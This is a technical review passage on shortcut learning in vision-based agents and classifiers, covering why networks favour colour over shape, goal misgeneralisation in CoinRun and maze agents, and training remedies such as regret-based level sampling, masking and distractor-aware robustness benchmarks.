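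One experiment used small mazes where the agent had to pick up a key and unlock a door. In training, the colour of the key and door always indicated where the door was. In the test, both were grey. An agent that had seen the full image in training lost 91% of the achievable reward, and retraining its later layers recovered about 70% of that loss. Its image layers had mostly kept the information about the door's location. A second agent could not see the door in training and had to infer its location from the colour. It lost 84% of the achievable reward, and the same retraining recovered only about a quarter of the loss. The results varied a lot between runs.

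The same procedure would help show whether the Jaco arm's filters are good enough. If retraining the later layers with the red cube in view restored most of the arm's performance, the filters must have been passing on enough information to tell a ball from a cube, and the remedy would be to train with suitable distractors. If performance did not return, the filters would have to change.

Saliency maps are most useful before a behavioural test, when they can suggest objects to alter that nobody had considered, such as the score in Amidar. Activation maximisation can suggest which property of an object to vary, such as colour in the case of the Fetch agents, for which it produced red pictures. Removing a filter or detector can show that the behaviour depends on it, but only if the researchers repeat the test in which the agent went wrong. For the red filters and the red cube, they would only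 need to rerun the distractor test with those filters switched off, without any new training.

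## Why colour is easier to learn than shape: theory and classifier experiments

Training an agent on a lone red ball determines the sum of its weights on redness (*a*) and roundness (*b*), but not how that sum is split between them. Researchers have mostly used image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a few classes, to study what determines the split. Classifiers take little compute to train, and the experimenter can make several cues predict the class exactly equally well.

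### Four cues of equal value

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, used 64-by-64-pixel pictures of a single simple object on a black background. In the training pictures, the object's colour, shape, size and orientation always changed together. Class 1 might contain only small red squares at one angle, for example, and class 2 only medium green ellipses at another. A network could label every training picture correctly by using any one of these properties.

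The test pictures combined the properties freely. To find out which cue a network had learned, Scimeca and colleagues calculated its unbiased accuracy for each cue, which is the share of answers that are correct if that cue alone determines the label. With *K* cues that each take *L* values, the unbiased accuracy for cue *k* is

acc(*k*) = (1/*L*^*K*) × Σ Pr[answer = class indicated by cue *k*]

where the sum runs over all *L*^*K* combinations. Four cues with three values each make 81 combinations. A network that uses only colour is right about all 81 when colour sets the label. When shape sets the label, it is right about the 27 in which shape and colour happen to indicate the same class, or 33.3%.

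The researchers trained three kinds of network. For a plain feedforward network and a vision transformer (which splits the image into patches and relates them to one another), unbiased accuracy was near 100% for colour and 33.3% for everything else. ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network, also relied mostly on colour but made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. Ten runs from different starting weights gave similar results. When colour no longer indicated the class, the networks relied mainly on size. This makes it more plausible that a network trained from scratch, such as the Jaco arm's, would favour large patches of red.

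The researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, in which ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label. The networks tended to use ethnicity most, but the three cues couldn't fully explain their perfect accuracy on photographs like those in the training set, so the networks must also have used a cue that nobody had labelled.

### Short rules and the space of weights

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference for colour to the length of the rule a network has to learn. The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest computer program that carries it out. Nobody can compute it in general, so as a proxy they looked for the smallest network that could learn each cue with less than 1% error on the training images, using versions of ResNet20 with different numbers of channels.

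| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

They combine this ranking with an argument by Valle-Pérez and colleagues that a network with random weights computes a particular function *f* with probability at most roughly 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*), where *K*(*f*) is the function's complexity and *a* and *b* are constants. If *a* is 1, making the function's shortest description ten bits longer lowers this limit about a thousandfold. Simple rules can therefore occupy much more of the space of possible weights than complex ones, and training would be more likely to end at a simple rule.

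One experiment tested part of this. It took a ResNet20 that classified by shape, shifted its weights by a random amount and retrained it on pictures where all the cues agreed. Larger shifts made the retrained network rely more on colour. A network that began with colour returned to colour even after large shifts. This is good evidence that colour rules occupy a wider region of weight space, at least around the solutions tested. But by this measure shape came ahead of size, which reverses their order in both the table and the original preference test.

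The rest of the argument is by analogy. The number of parameters a network needs is different from the length of a program, and it also depends on how well training works in a very small network. The inequality gives only an upper limit and applies to random weights, whereas training changes the weights step by step to reduce the error. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes earlier work that partly addresses this difference. In that work, optimisers that don't follow gradients also favour simple solutions, as expected if those solutions take up more of the space of possible weights. Gradient descent itself could still add a further push towards colour.

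### How easily training can extract a cue

Colour has an advantage before training starts. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) tried to decode an object's properties from the upper layers of untrained networks with random weights. In the last convolutional layer of one network, colour could be decoded perfectly, shape less well, and texture least well. Even a random filter responds differently to red and green, so colour information is available to later layers from the start of training.

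A small calculation shows how such a head start can set the split between *a* and *b*. Suppose redness reaches the final layer of a network as a signal of strength 3, and roundness as a signal of strength 1. The network multiplies these by weights *u* and *v*, both initially zero, and the correct output for the red ball is 1. At each step, gradient descent changes *u* by three times as much as *v*, because *u* multiplies a signal three times as strong. Training stops when 3*u* + *v* = 1, which happens at *u* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.1. Colour then contributes 0.9 to the output and shape 0.1, so a signal three times as strong has nine times the influence, even though both cues predict the answer perfectly.

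Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that this example keeps apart. A cue's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it. They made pictures containing a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the class 90% of the time. As they enlarged the circle, an 18-layer convolutional network relied on it more. When the circle was much larger than the square, the network relied on it too heavily even if its colour was the less reliable of the two. (The agents in *Psychlab* also learned about large objects sooner.)

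They also derive a rule for the trade-off in a wide network with one hidden layer and ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero. Each cue has an average signal μ, which grows with its predictivity, and an amplification *a*, which represents its availability. The network is biased towards the more available cue if that cue has the larger product *a*μ. For example, if one cue is right 90% of the time, the network should prefer a second cue with twice the amplification as long as the second is right more than about 74% of the time. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference between the cues appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the rule gives the direction of the bias but is a poor guide to its size.

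Their linear networks showed little bias. This doesn't contradict the calculation with *u* and *v*, because their cues sometimes disagreed during training. A linear network can use those examples to learn how much weight to give each cue and so correct an early preference. If the red ball is the only object in the scene, redness and roundness never disagree, so nothing corrects the preference.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) describes the head start as a difference in speed. In very wide networks, the error splits into independent patterns, and each shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλ*t*), where *t* is training time, η is the step size and λ is a number that depends on the network and the data. If λ is ten times as large for one pattern as for another, 63% of the error on the slower pattern remains when the network has removed 99% of the error on the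 faster one. Shortcut features had large values of λ and kept more influence after training. In this theory, the advantage comes from the share of training pictures that fit the shortcut, typically 95% in the paper's examples, so it can't explain a preference between two cues that both fit every picture.

### When more data helps

If colour is only slightly unreliable, a network may eventually abandon it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when this happens by treating learning as data compression. Each rule has a fixed cost *C*, the number of bits needed to describe it, and a cost *d* for each training example, the number of extra bits needed to correct its predictions. The total for *N* examples is *C* + *Nd*. Shape becomes the cheaper rule once

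*N* > (*C*(shape) − *C*(colour)) / (*d*(colour) − *d*(shape))

Suppose the shape rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the colour rule. If the colour rule needs an extra half a bit per picture, the network should switch to shape after 2,000 pictures. If it needs only 0.05 bits more per picture, the network should switch after 20,000. If colour is always right, the colour rule needs no extra bits and the network never switches.

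Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, where networks had to decide whether a digit was above or below 5. The digit's colour also usually indicated the answer. In some versions, a pattern at the edge of the picture did too, and it was more reliable than the digit's shape but harder to learn. They varied how reliable or complex the cues were and recorded how much data networks needed to switch from one cue to another. The predicted and observed amounts had a correlation of 0.976.

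Part of this agreement is built into the method, which measures the complexity of a rule by how much data a network needs to learn it, so it isn't surprising that networks use quickly learned rules first. Stronger evidence for the theory is that it correctly predicted how much data it takes for one cue to overtake another. The theory also suggests why pre-trained networks might cope better with distractors, since a network that has already learned to recognise shapes needs less data to use them in a new task.

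Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tracked how networks learned similar coloured digits during training. The networks learned colour almost at once and relied mainly on the digit itself only later. They could improve because going by colour gave the wrong answer for some training pictures. An arm that trains only with a red ball gets no such pictures, so a longer run or more ball positions would probably not help.

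A network may detect shape without using it. In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues (not the group that wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*) trained networks on pairs of images joined together, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on one side and a car or truck on the other. Either half was enough to determine the label, but the networks' answers depended entirely on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this experiment and finds, by picking out the networks' strongest components, that the networks do respond to the vehicles. The robot arms' networks may also detect shape without using it, and retraining their later layers, as Hüyük and colleagues did with their maze agents, would help to test this.

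It's also unclear whether the bias comes from the networks or from the data. Networks first learn differences between the average pictures of each class, then how pixels vary together, and only later more intricate patterns. Colour is often a difference in averages, while shape usually depends on how pixels vary together. But *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on how networks change during training, points out that networks might learn whatever patterns occur most often, and that natural data may contain more of the simple ones. This explanation is harder to believe for colour, because all four cues occurred equally often in the balanced pictures of Scimeca and colleagues.

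### A stable part and a part that changes with the level

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, study a similar ambiguity in agents. They divide what an agent sees into a part that depends on the situation in the same way on every level, such as the player's figure and the enemies, and a part that relates to it differently from level to level, such as the scenery. Each part can contain enough information to choose the right action.

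In the simplest version, an agent needs to move a distance *x* to reach its target. The stable part of the picture displays *x* on every level. On the training level, the background also happens to display *x*. The agent moves by α times the stable part plus (1 − α) times the background, which is α*x* + (1 − α)*x* = *x* for any α. Every mix of the two therefore produces the same movement and reward. On a new level, the background displays −*x*, and the movement becomes α*x* − (1 − α)*x* = (2α − 1)*x*. With a target 10 cm to the right, the result depends on α:

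| Weight on stable part (α) | Movement on training level | Movement on new level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm right | 10 cm right |
| 0.75 | 10 cm right | 5 cm right |
| 0.5 | 10 cm right | None |
| 0.25 | 10 cm right | 5 cm left |

The general version replaces these numbers with matrices. The situation is a list of numbers *s*, and the best action is *Ps* for some matrix *P*. The agent sees *Ws* and *Vs*, where *W* is the same on every level and *V* is different on each. Both are chosen so that they can be undone: *W*ᵀ*W* and *V*ᵀ*V* equal the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. An agent that applies α*PW*ᵀ to the first part and (1 − α)*PV*ᵀ to the second therefore takes the action

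α*PW*ᵀ*Ws* + (1 − α)*PV*ᵀ*Vs* = α*Ps* + (1 − α)*Ps* = *Ps*

On a new level with a different matrix *V*′, the second term becomes (1 − α)*PV*ᵀ*V*′*s*. *V*ᵀ*V*′ is no longer the identity, so this term adds essentially random movement unless α is 1.

Gradient descent doesn't set α to 1 by itself. Song and colleagues derive the solution it reaches in a one-step version of the problem when the weights start at zero. With *m* training levels whose backgrounds are unrelated, the stable part gets a weight of *m*/(*m* + 1). This weight is 0.5 with one level, which would leave the agent in the table standing still on the new level, and 0.9 with nine. If the weights start at random values instead, some of the initial weight on the background also remains, because the training levels never produce the observations that would correct it.

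The researchers found a real case in the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where agents earned reward for moving forward through 47 training levels. Saliency maps highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen. To test whether the timer was useful, the researchers trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard and timer, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 points. It could presumably learn when to jump on each level from the time alone. They then trained ordinary agents with the scoreboard and timer blacked out. The average score on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of about 40 across repeated runs.

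This shows that the scoreboard did some harm, but the agents still scored far lower on the new levels than in training. Most of the gap evidently had other causes, perhaps the clouds and background textures that the saliency maps also highlighted.

Unlike the scoreboard, the red ball's colour and shape both stay the same on every training level. Adding more levels makes the scoreboard less useful but leaves red as reliable as before. The algebra with α still applies to redness and roundness, but only scenes in which a red object isn't round, or a round object isn't red, can reduce the weight on redness.

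### What changes when the agent learns from reward

A classifier is trained with the right answer for each picture, while the Jaco arm gets a single reward of 1 or 0 after up to 100 steps, which makes its weight updates much noisier. Li and colleagues found that their networks relied more on colour when the pictures were noisy, but less when the updates were noisier because each used fewer pictures. Their theory assumes that the intended cue is right in cases where the shortcut is wrong. Training with a lone red ball has no such cases, so the finding doesn't show that sparse reward protects the arm against shortcuts.

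An agent also gathers its own data. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the idea that simple rules take up more space to this setting. They analyse an idealised learner that weighs up all possible policies after *n* episodes. It prefers policies with a low value of

*nG* + λ log *n*

*G* is the policy's regret, meaning how far its average return falls short of the best possible. λ measures complexity and is low when many nearby settings of the weights do about equally well. Early in training, a simple policy with some regret can be favoured over a more complex one with less regret. The more complex policy becomes favoured when *n*/log *n* exceeds the difference in λ divided by the difference in *G*. If "go to red" and "go to the red ball" earn the same return, the difference in *G* is zero, and the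 simpler policy remains favoured however long training lasts. This matches the result from data compression.

One test of the theory used a maze where a mouse seeks cheese. The cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. Agents tended to learn in sudden jumps. They first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and picked up the cheese if they could on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. The estimated complexity, averaged over 25 agents, rose from 28 to 126 to 329 across these stages. So agents trained with reward can indeed learn simple, wrong goals before the right one.

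The mathematics applies to the idealised learner, and Elliott and colleagues do not settle how closely ordinary training follows it. Their agents received a grid with separate codes for walls, mouse and cheese, so they did not need to recognise the cheese by its colour or shape. Estimating λ for one arm that follows anything red and another that recognises the ball would test the theory on colour directly.

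Gathering its own data can also help an agent if the training scene includes a distractor that exposes the shortcut. For example, an arm that follows red will keep going to an unrewarded red cube, and these mistakes provide the counterexamples it needs. A classifier trained on a fixed set of images gets only the counterexamples that someone included.

Agents often have small networks, but limited capacity is unlikely to be why they ignore shape. The two smaller networks that Song and colleagues compared have about 600,000 parameters each, while Scimeca and colleagues trained a network with only 17,600 to recognise shape. Adding layers might even make agents more likely to ignore shape, since Hermann and colleagues found that depth increased the bias towards available cues. Song and colleagues, however, found that larger networks often coped better with new levels. These results don't necessarily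 conflict, because the scrambled backgrounds in Song and colleagues' study were not an especially easy cue.

A more likely reason is that reaching a lone red ball requires very little visual processing. If the ball always covers the same number of pixels and nothing else is red, a network can find the ball's horizontal position by multiplying each pixel's red value by the pixel's horizontal position and adding up the results. This needs no hidden layers and no comparison between neighbouring pixels. The arm only has to tell one object from the background, whereas a classifier of red, green and blue objects has to tell several objects apart.

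### Stable preferences in classifiers, split preferences in mazes

Each classifier favoured colour in all ten runs, while maze agents that differed only in their seed split between a yellow gem and a green line. This contrast may be partly due to the number of runs. If a quarter of classifiers didn't favour colour, ten runs would still show no exceptions about 6% of the time. But ten runs would almost certainly have revealed a split as even as the one in the mazes.

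The tests also define colour differently. Suppose a classifier learns to sort red, green and blue objects into classes 1, 2 and 3. One network might check the red and green channels and put everything else in class 3. Another might check the blue and green channels and put everything else in class 1. Both would score 100% for colour, because the test uses the same three colours as training. But given a magenta object, which is bright in the red and blue channels, the first would choose class 1 and the second class 3. Classifiers could therefore vary as much as the maze agents in which channels they use without anyone noticing.

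The simplicity account predicts this pattern. In the classifier experiment, colour needed about a fifteenth as many parameters as shape, so agents should favour colour nearly every time. Finding yellow through the red channel is no simpler than finding it through the green one, so small differences in the starting weights or the scenery can determine which channel an agent uses. *What shapes feature representations?* suggests testing this by measuring how easily each channel can be read from each maze agent's network before training, then checking whether the more readable channel predicts which line the agent later follows.

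This still doesn't explain why some maze agents followed shape, or why Brown and Young found that most of their shapes had more influence than any colour. Shape was probably much easier to learn in those mazes. To label shapes, the networks of Scimeca and colleagues had to recognise a square at any position, size or angle. A maze target always has the same size and angle, so a single small filter may be enough to detect it. The figure of 17,600 parameters is for recognising shape in one set of pictures, and a fixed drawing of a line might need few more parameters than its colour. Drawing the line at random sizes and angles during training would test this explanation. If it is right, many more agents should then follow colour.

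## Changing the training environment to remove the shortcut

If an agent follows red because red always marked the target in training, it should rely on red less after training in scenes where red sometimes marks something else. If this change removes the failure, the correlation was probably part of the cause. But varied training can also help for unrelated reasons, so a good experiment also needs a comparison with agents whose training varied just as much in some other respect.

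### A coin at the end of every level

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and earns 10 points for touching the coin, which ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to a random accessible place, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

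They then trained several agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Randomizing its position in only 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. The agents differed only in how the coin was placed during training, so this is good evidence that its fixed position had caused the shortcut.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the original experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got 59.13% of randomly placed coins. A crude policy that only ran and jumped to the right got 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it was better at dodging obstacles.

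These figures suggest roughly how small a loss of reward is enough for training to correct the shortcut. If 2% of levels have a randomly placed coin, an agent that misses 41% of those coins loses only about 0.8% of its possible reward. This fits the data-compression account of learning, in which a learner drops even a slightly unreliable cue once it has enough data.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the part of the network that predicts future reward, and found that its prediction rose near the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the end wall permeable, the prediction was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Apparently, the part that predicts reward had learned the shortcut "be at the wall", while the part that chooses movements had learned "move right". Correcting the agent's movements might therefore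 leave a faulty reward prediction in place, and that prediction would influence any further training.

### A hundred thousand levels of the same kind

The researchers who removed the buzzsaw detector from a CoinRun agent also varied the number of training levels. They trained two agents for each number and tested them on new levels. The table gives the average for each pair.

| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels | Detectors judged interpretable |
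|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 74.2% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 97.5% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 84% |

For the last column, two researchers judged whether each of eight detectors kept responding to the same kind of object and affected the predicted chance of success in a sensible way. They often disagreed; for one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher's score was 52.5% and the other's was 8.75%. They could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, so they describe these results as mainly illustrative.

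An agent trained on only 100 levels seemed to have used irrelevant background objects to memorise how long each level takes. With many more levels, agents developed recognisable detectors for coins and enemies. But the game varies only the layout of its levels and draws its objects from a small set of fixed pictures. The network's early layers still seemed to consist mostly of memorised colour patterns for recognising those pictures.

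The coin was at the end of every level here too, so an agent that ignored it and ran right could still have completed 99% of new levels. Langosco and colleagues' first agent, also trained on 100,000 levels, did ignore the coin. Training on a thousand times as many levels stopped agents from memorising individual levels but could not remove the position shortcut. Moving the coin in 2% of levels mostly removed it, so variety helps only if it is in the feature that the agent relies on.

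### How many counterexamples it takes

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze. At first the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the agents learned to go there. The researchers then placed it at random within a region around the corner and made this region larger for each new agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still used location as a cue unless the region was quite large.

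This correction was much slower than in CoinRun, perhaps because the counterexamples were weaker. If the cheese is always near the corner, an agent can still head for the corner and look for the cheese once it gets close, whereas a coin in the middle of a level directly contradicts "move right". Similarly, varying the red ball's colour between crimson and orange might achieve less than occasionally adding a red cube.

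The 2% figure does not hold in every environment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* varied the share of "distinguishing" levels, in which the shortcut and the real goal require different behaviour, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Agents unlearned a preference for a corner only when these levels made up about 10% of the total. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough. A dish without cheese is a distractor in the sense used here, so this result is closer to the red cube case than the CoinRun result is. However, the agents received a separate grid for each kind of object, so they did not have to recognise anything by colour.

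The paper also proves that rare counterexamples may not be enough to remove the shortcut. Suppose the return in every level lies between 0 and 1, and training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If a share α of levels is distinguishing, a policy that follows the shortcut everywhere can have an average return within α of the best possible. Training can therefore stop at the shortcut when α is no larger than ε. If ε is 0.02, making 1% of levels distinguishing doesn't guarantee that the agent will abandon the shortcut. The proof shows only that this outcome is possible, and the learner's biases determine how likely it is.

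One remedy is to train more often on levels where the agent has high regret (a return far below the best possible). An agent that follows the dish has no regret when the cheese is on it and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere. The method samples new levels, estimates the agent's regret on each, keeps those with the highest regret and trains on them repeatedly. In the corner maze, all versions of this method worked when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the total instead of 10%. When a separate program calculated the exact regret, the most flexible version worked in all three test games with as few as 1 distinguishing level in 100,000.

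Designers usually don't know the best possible return, so they estimate it, for example from the agent's best score on that level. With this estimate, the same version did worse than ordinary random training in a game with keys and chests, where high scores rarely happen by chance. The method also can't select a level that never comes up. If there were no distinguishing levels at the start, it could succeed only if it could create them by editing other levels. To use it against the colour shortcut, a designer would still have to include red cubes among the possible objects, but would not have to work out how often they should appear.

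Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the CoinRun agent without giving it any rewards in the new levels. Their agent explored 50 levels with the coin moved, and a program then guessed that the reward had been for either reaching the right-hand end or reaching the coin. A person chose between these guesses by looking at two pictures, and the agent trained on the chosen one. It then got 71.70% of the coins, recovering less than a third of those the standard agent had missed. The program belongs to the company Aligned AI, which makes the result hard for others to check. Still, asking a person is sensible when training leaves the goal ambiguous, as it did for the agents that had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line.

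### From positions to colours

These experiments concern shortcuts based on positions, directions or accompanying objects. The same reasoning should apply to colour, because an agent loses reward by following any unreliable cue. However, colour may require a different amount of variety in training, since that depends on how much easier the shortcut is to learn and how much reward the agent loses by following it.

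The Jaco arm reached the ball in only 27% of episodes with a red cube present. If a cube appeared in 2% of its training scenes, an arm that behaved this way would lose about 1.5% of its possible successes, nearly twice the loss in CoinRun. Adding cubes to a few per cent of training scenes might therefore be enough to remove the shortcut.

Adding red cubes could also create a new shortcut. If the cube always looks larger than the ball, an arm can learn to go to the smaller red patch. The cubes and balls would therefore have to vary in size. Moving the coin in CoinRun teaches the agent to look for the coin, but the agent could still recognise it by either its shape or its yellow colour.

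### Penalising a changed response

Randomising colours also makes a task harder, because the agent has to learn it in many different-looking scenes at once. In *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) let the agent act in a scene with fixed colours and used recoloured images only to calculate a penalty. For each image *s*, they made a recoloured copy φ(*s*), passed both through the network and compared the outputs of the last hidden layer, *f*. The quantity that training tries to reduce is

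L = L(RL) + λ × average of ‖*f*(*s*) − *f*(φ(*s*))‖²

where L(RL) is the usual loss of the learning algorithm and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the last hidden layer had two units, with outputs (0.2, 0.9) for the original image and (0.5, 0.5) for the copy, the squared distance would be 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. The network could avoid the penalty entirely by giving the same output for every image, but it would then have no basis for choosing actions, and L(RL) would stay high.

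The idea comes from a bound on how much recolouring can change the agent's return. Let *K* be the largest change in the action probabilities per unit of change in the image, *d* the distance between two colour schemes, and *r* the largest reward per step. The returns under the two schemes differ by at most

2*rKd* / (1 − γ)²

A smaller *K* therefore guarantees a smaller difference, but the guarantee is weak. With γ at 0.99, a *Kd* of 0.001 still allows a difference of 20*r*, even though the total return can't exceed 100*r*. The penalty is also applied to a hidden layer, so it reduces *K* only indirectly.

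Slaoui and colleagues tested the method with ten training seeds on a game in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. They drew background colours from either an eighth or half of all RGB colours. Agents trained with ordinary randomisation learned slowly with the smaller range and did worse with the larger one. The penalised agents learned about as quickly with either range as agents that saw only a white background, and they scored consistently well across colours. In a car-racing game with the full range of colours and five seeds, agents trained with ordinary randomisation failed altogether, while the penalised agents drove well on both the original and recoloured tracks.

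These tests changed only background colours, so they don't show whether the method would help an agent tell its target from a distractor. That would depend on how the copy is altered. Adding a red cube would teach the arm to ignore the cube, but replacing the red ball with a yellow one would teach it to treat the two balls alike, which is harmful if it has to choose between them.

Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, fine-tuned two vision-language-action models with reward, using two altered copies of each image. One copy had the distractors removed and the background replaced, and the other had the target object moved. Training penalised the model for choosing different actions on the copy without distractors than on the original image, and encouraged it, up to a limit, to choose different actions when the target had moved. Without this encouragement, a model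 might learn to ignore the target along with everything else.

The method raised the average success rate by 16.62 percentage points for one model and 9.10 for the other, compared with ordinary fine-tuning by proximal policy optimisation. These averages cover new textures, target positions, camera angles and lighting as well as new distractors, so they don't show how much the method helps with distractors alone. The method also needs the simulator to identify which pixels belong to the target, information that the reward doesn't provide.

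Reducing a policy's sensitivity to distractors does not guarantee good performance. In *What Matters, When?* (2026), a robot policy trained on demonstrations reacted less to distractors than a competing policy did. But when it picked the right object, it placed that object correctly only 66.3% of the time, compared with 100% for the competing policy.

### Masking irrelevant pixels

Another approach is to hide irrelevant parts of the image before the agent uses it. *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network, the Masker, that gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying the image by these numbers darkens some pixels and leaves others visible. The Masker increases the agent's number of weights by only 0.2%.

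The Masker learns which pixels matter without labels, by reducing the errors of the critic, the part of the agent that predicts future reward. Hiding the target makes these predictions worse, so the Masker learns to leave it visible. To help the Masker identify irrelevant pixels, the researchers blend each training image with a random photograph. Pixels that change independently of reward then disturb the critic's predictions, and darkening them reduces the error.

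Grooten and colleagues trained agents on six simulated tasks with plain backgrounds, then tested them with unfamiliar videos covering the entire background. These are the average returns over five seeds:

| Training | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 175 | 183 |
| Images blended with photographs | 481 | 664 |

The mask made little difference without the photographs, presumably because the Masker then had no evidence about what to ignore. With the photographs, its effect varied by task. The return rose from 327 to 758 when the agent had to catch a ball in a cup, but fell slightly, from 526 to 504, when a figure had to walk.

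The researchers also trained a physical robot arm to point a camera at a red circle on a monitor, then tested it with videos playing behind the circle. Near the end of each test episode, the arm with the Masker received a reward of 0.74 per step, compared with 0.47 for the best other method. It received 1.95 on the plain background, so the videos still lowered its reward substantially.

This does not test the red-ball problem, because the reward came from counting red pixels in the camera image, with pixels near the centre counting for more. At the settings used, 72 red pixels at the centre of the 160-by-90 image would earn the maximum of 4 points. Following red was therefore the intended behaviour, and a red car in a background video would presumably have earned points too. If the Masker trained with a lone red ball, training would not have taught it to hide a red cube that appeared only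 in the test.

### What current benchmarks change

Many tests of visual robustness derive from *The Distracting Control Suite*, which changes how a scene looks but adds no distractor objects. When agents trained without any of these changes were tested on it, the best lost half their score at 60% of the maximum colour change, at 20% of the maximum camera change, or when a video made up less than a tenth of the background.

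Training with random colours barely improved the agents' robustness to colour changes. This seems to contradict the idea that breaking a correlation removes a shortcut, but the agents already coped fairly well with new colours, so they had less to gain. Most of the tasks also involve controlling a single figure with nothing similar nearby, so the agent doesn't need colour to choose between objects.

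*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) is a method for agents that plan by predicting the consequences of their actions. These agents compress each image into a list of numbers and predict how the list will change. An unfamiliar background distorts the list, and the error can grow with each predicted step.

VIGOR shifts all its training images by a few pixels and blends half of them with photographs. It trains the agent to predict, from both kinds of image, what it will later see in images without photographs. A penalty also keeps the compressed representations of the two versions of an image similar. Blending every image, which left no shifted-only images for comparison, cut performance on two simpler control tasks to 62% of the full method's.

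Park and colleagues trained all agents in unaltered scenes and tested them with ten seeds. On six simulated control tasks, VIGOR had an average return of 777.6, compared with 752.0 for the next best method and 599.1 for the planning agent it was built on. On four robot-arm tasks, the averages were 131.8, 91.8 and 40.2. VIGOR's returns on the robot-arm tasks ranged from 15.5 for placing a nut onto a peg to 332.6 for putting a peg in a hole.

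The tests cover seven kinds of change: the colour of the agent's body, the background's colour, background videos, the camera's position, and the position, colour and movement of the light. None of these adds an object that resembles the target, so VIGOR could do well on all seven and still fail to distinguish a red ball from a red cube.

Other recent methods have the same gap in their tests:

- *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes the colours of the image or puts videos in the background.
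- *TaskSense* (2026) also uses moving backgrounds. Its agent had a 23% higher return than DreamerV3 on them but a 9% lower one on plain scenes.
- *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) tests agents on new background videos. Only its own agent and a simplified version of it solved the task of moving an arm to a target, although this task is simpler in structure than the others.

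Researchers are beginning to use rival objects to test agents that plan towards a goal supplied by the experimenter. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) adds moving distractors that resemble the target to tasks such as moving a cube with a robot arm, with nine levels of difficulty. The task stays the same as the number of distractors rises, so these tests can show how performance changes with more distractors. They don't test what an agent would learn about its target from reward alone.

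*CF-JEPA* (2026) also increased the number of distractors and found that one earlier model still scored 0.73 on a cube task with 128 of them. But success on that task stayed the same when the camera moved so far that the robot was out of view. The controller did not need the current image once it had the goal, so the distractors were unlikely to affect it.

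## Distractors and colour cues in robot models trained on demonstrations

Developers usually start a vision-language-action model from a network pre-trained on large numbers of images and texts. They then train it to imitate the movements in demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot carrying out a task, each paired with an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate". Most of these models never receive a reward, so tests on them can show whether shortcuts persist in large pre-trained models, but not how learning from reward produces shortcuts.

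SmolVLA and π0.5, two of the most widely tested models, have 450 million and 3.6 billion weights respectively. An instruction such as "pick up the red ball" specifies both the colour and the shape of the target, but this information helps only if the models use it.

### Success without instructions

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested three models on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, with and without the written instruction. These are the success rates:

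| Model | With instruction | Without instruction | Without instruction, shared scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |

The last column covers a group of ten tasks that all take place in the same scene. A robot that always performed the same task would succeed 10% of the time, about the same rate as two of the models. In the other groups, a robot can largely infer the task from the scene.

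π0's low score doesn't prove that it understands instructions, because a missing instruction is also an unfamiliar input that could disrupt it. *LangForce* (2026) avoids this problem by training a model without instructions from the start. On 24 tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions.

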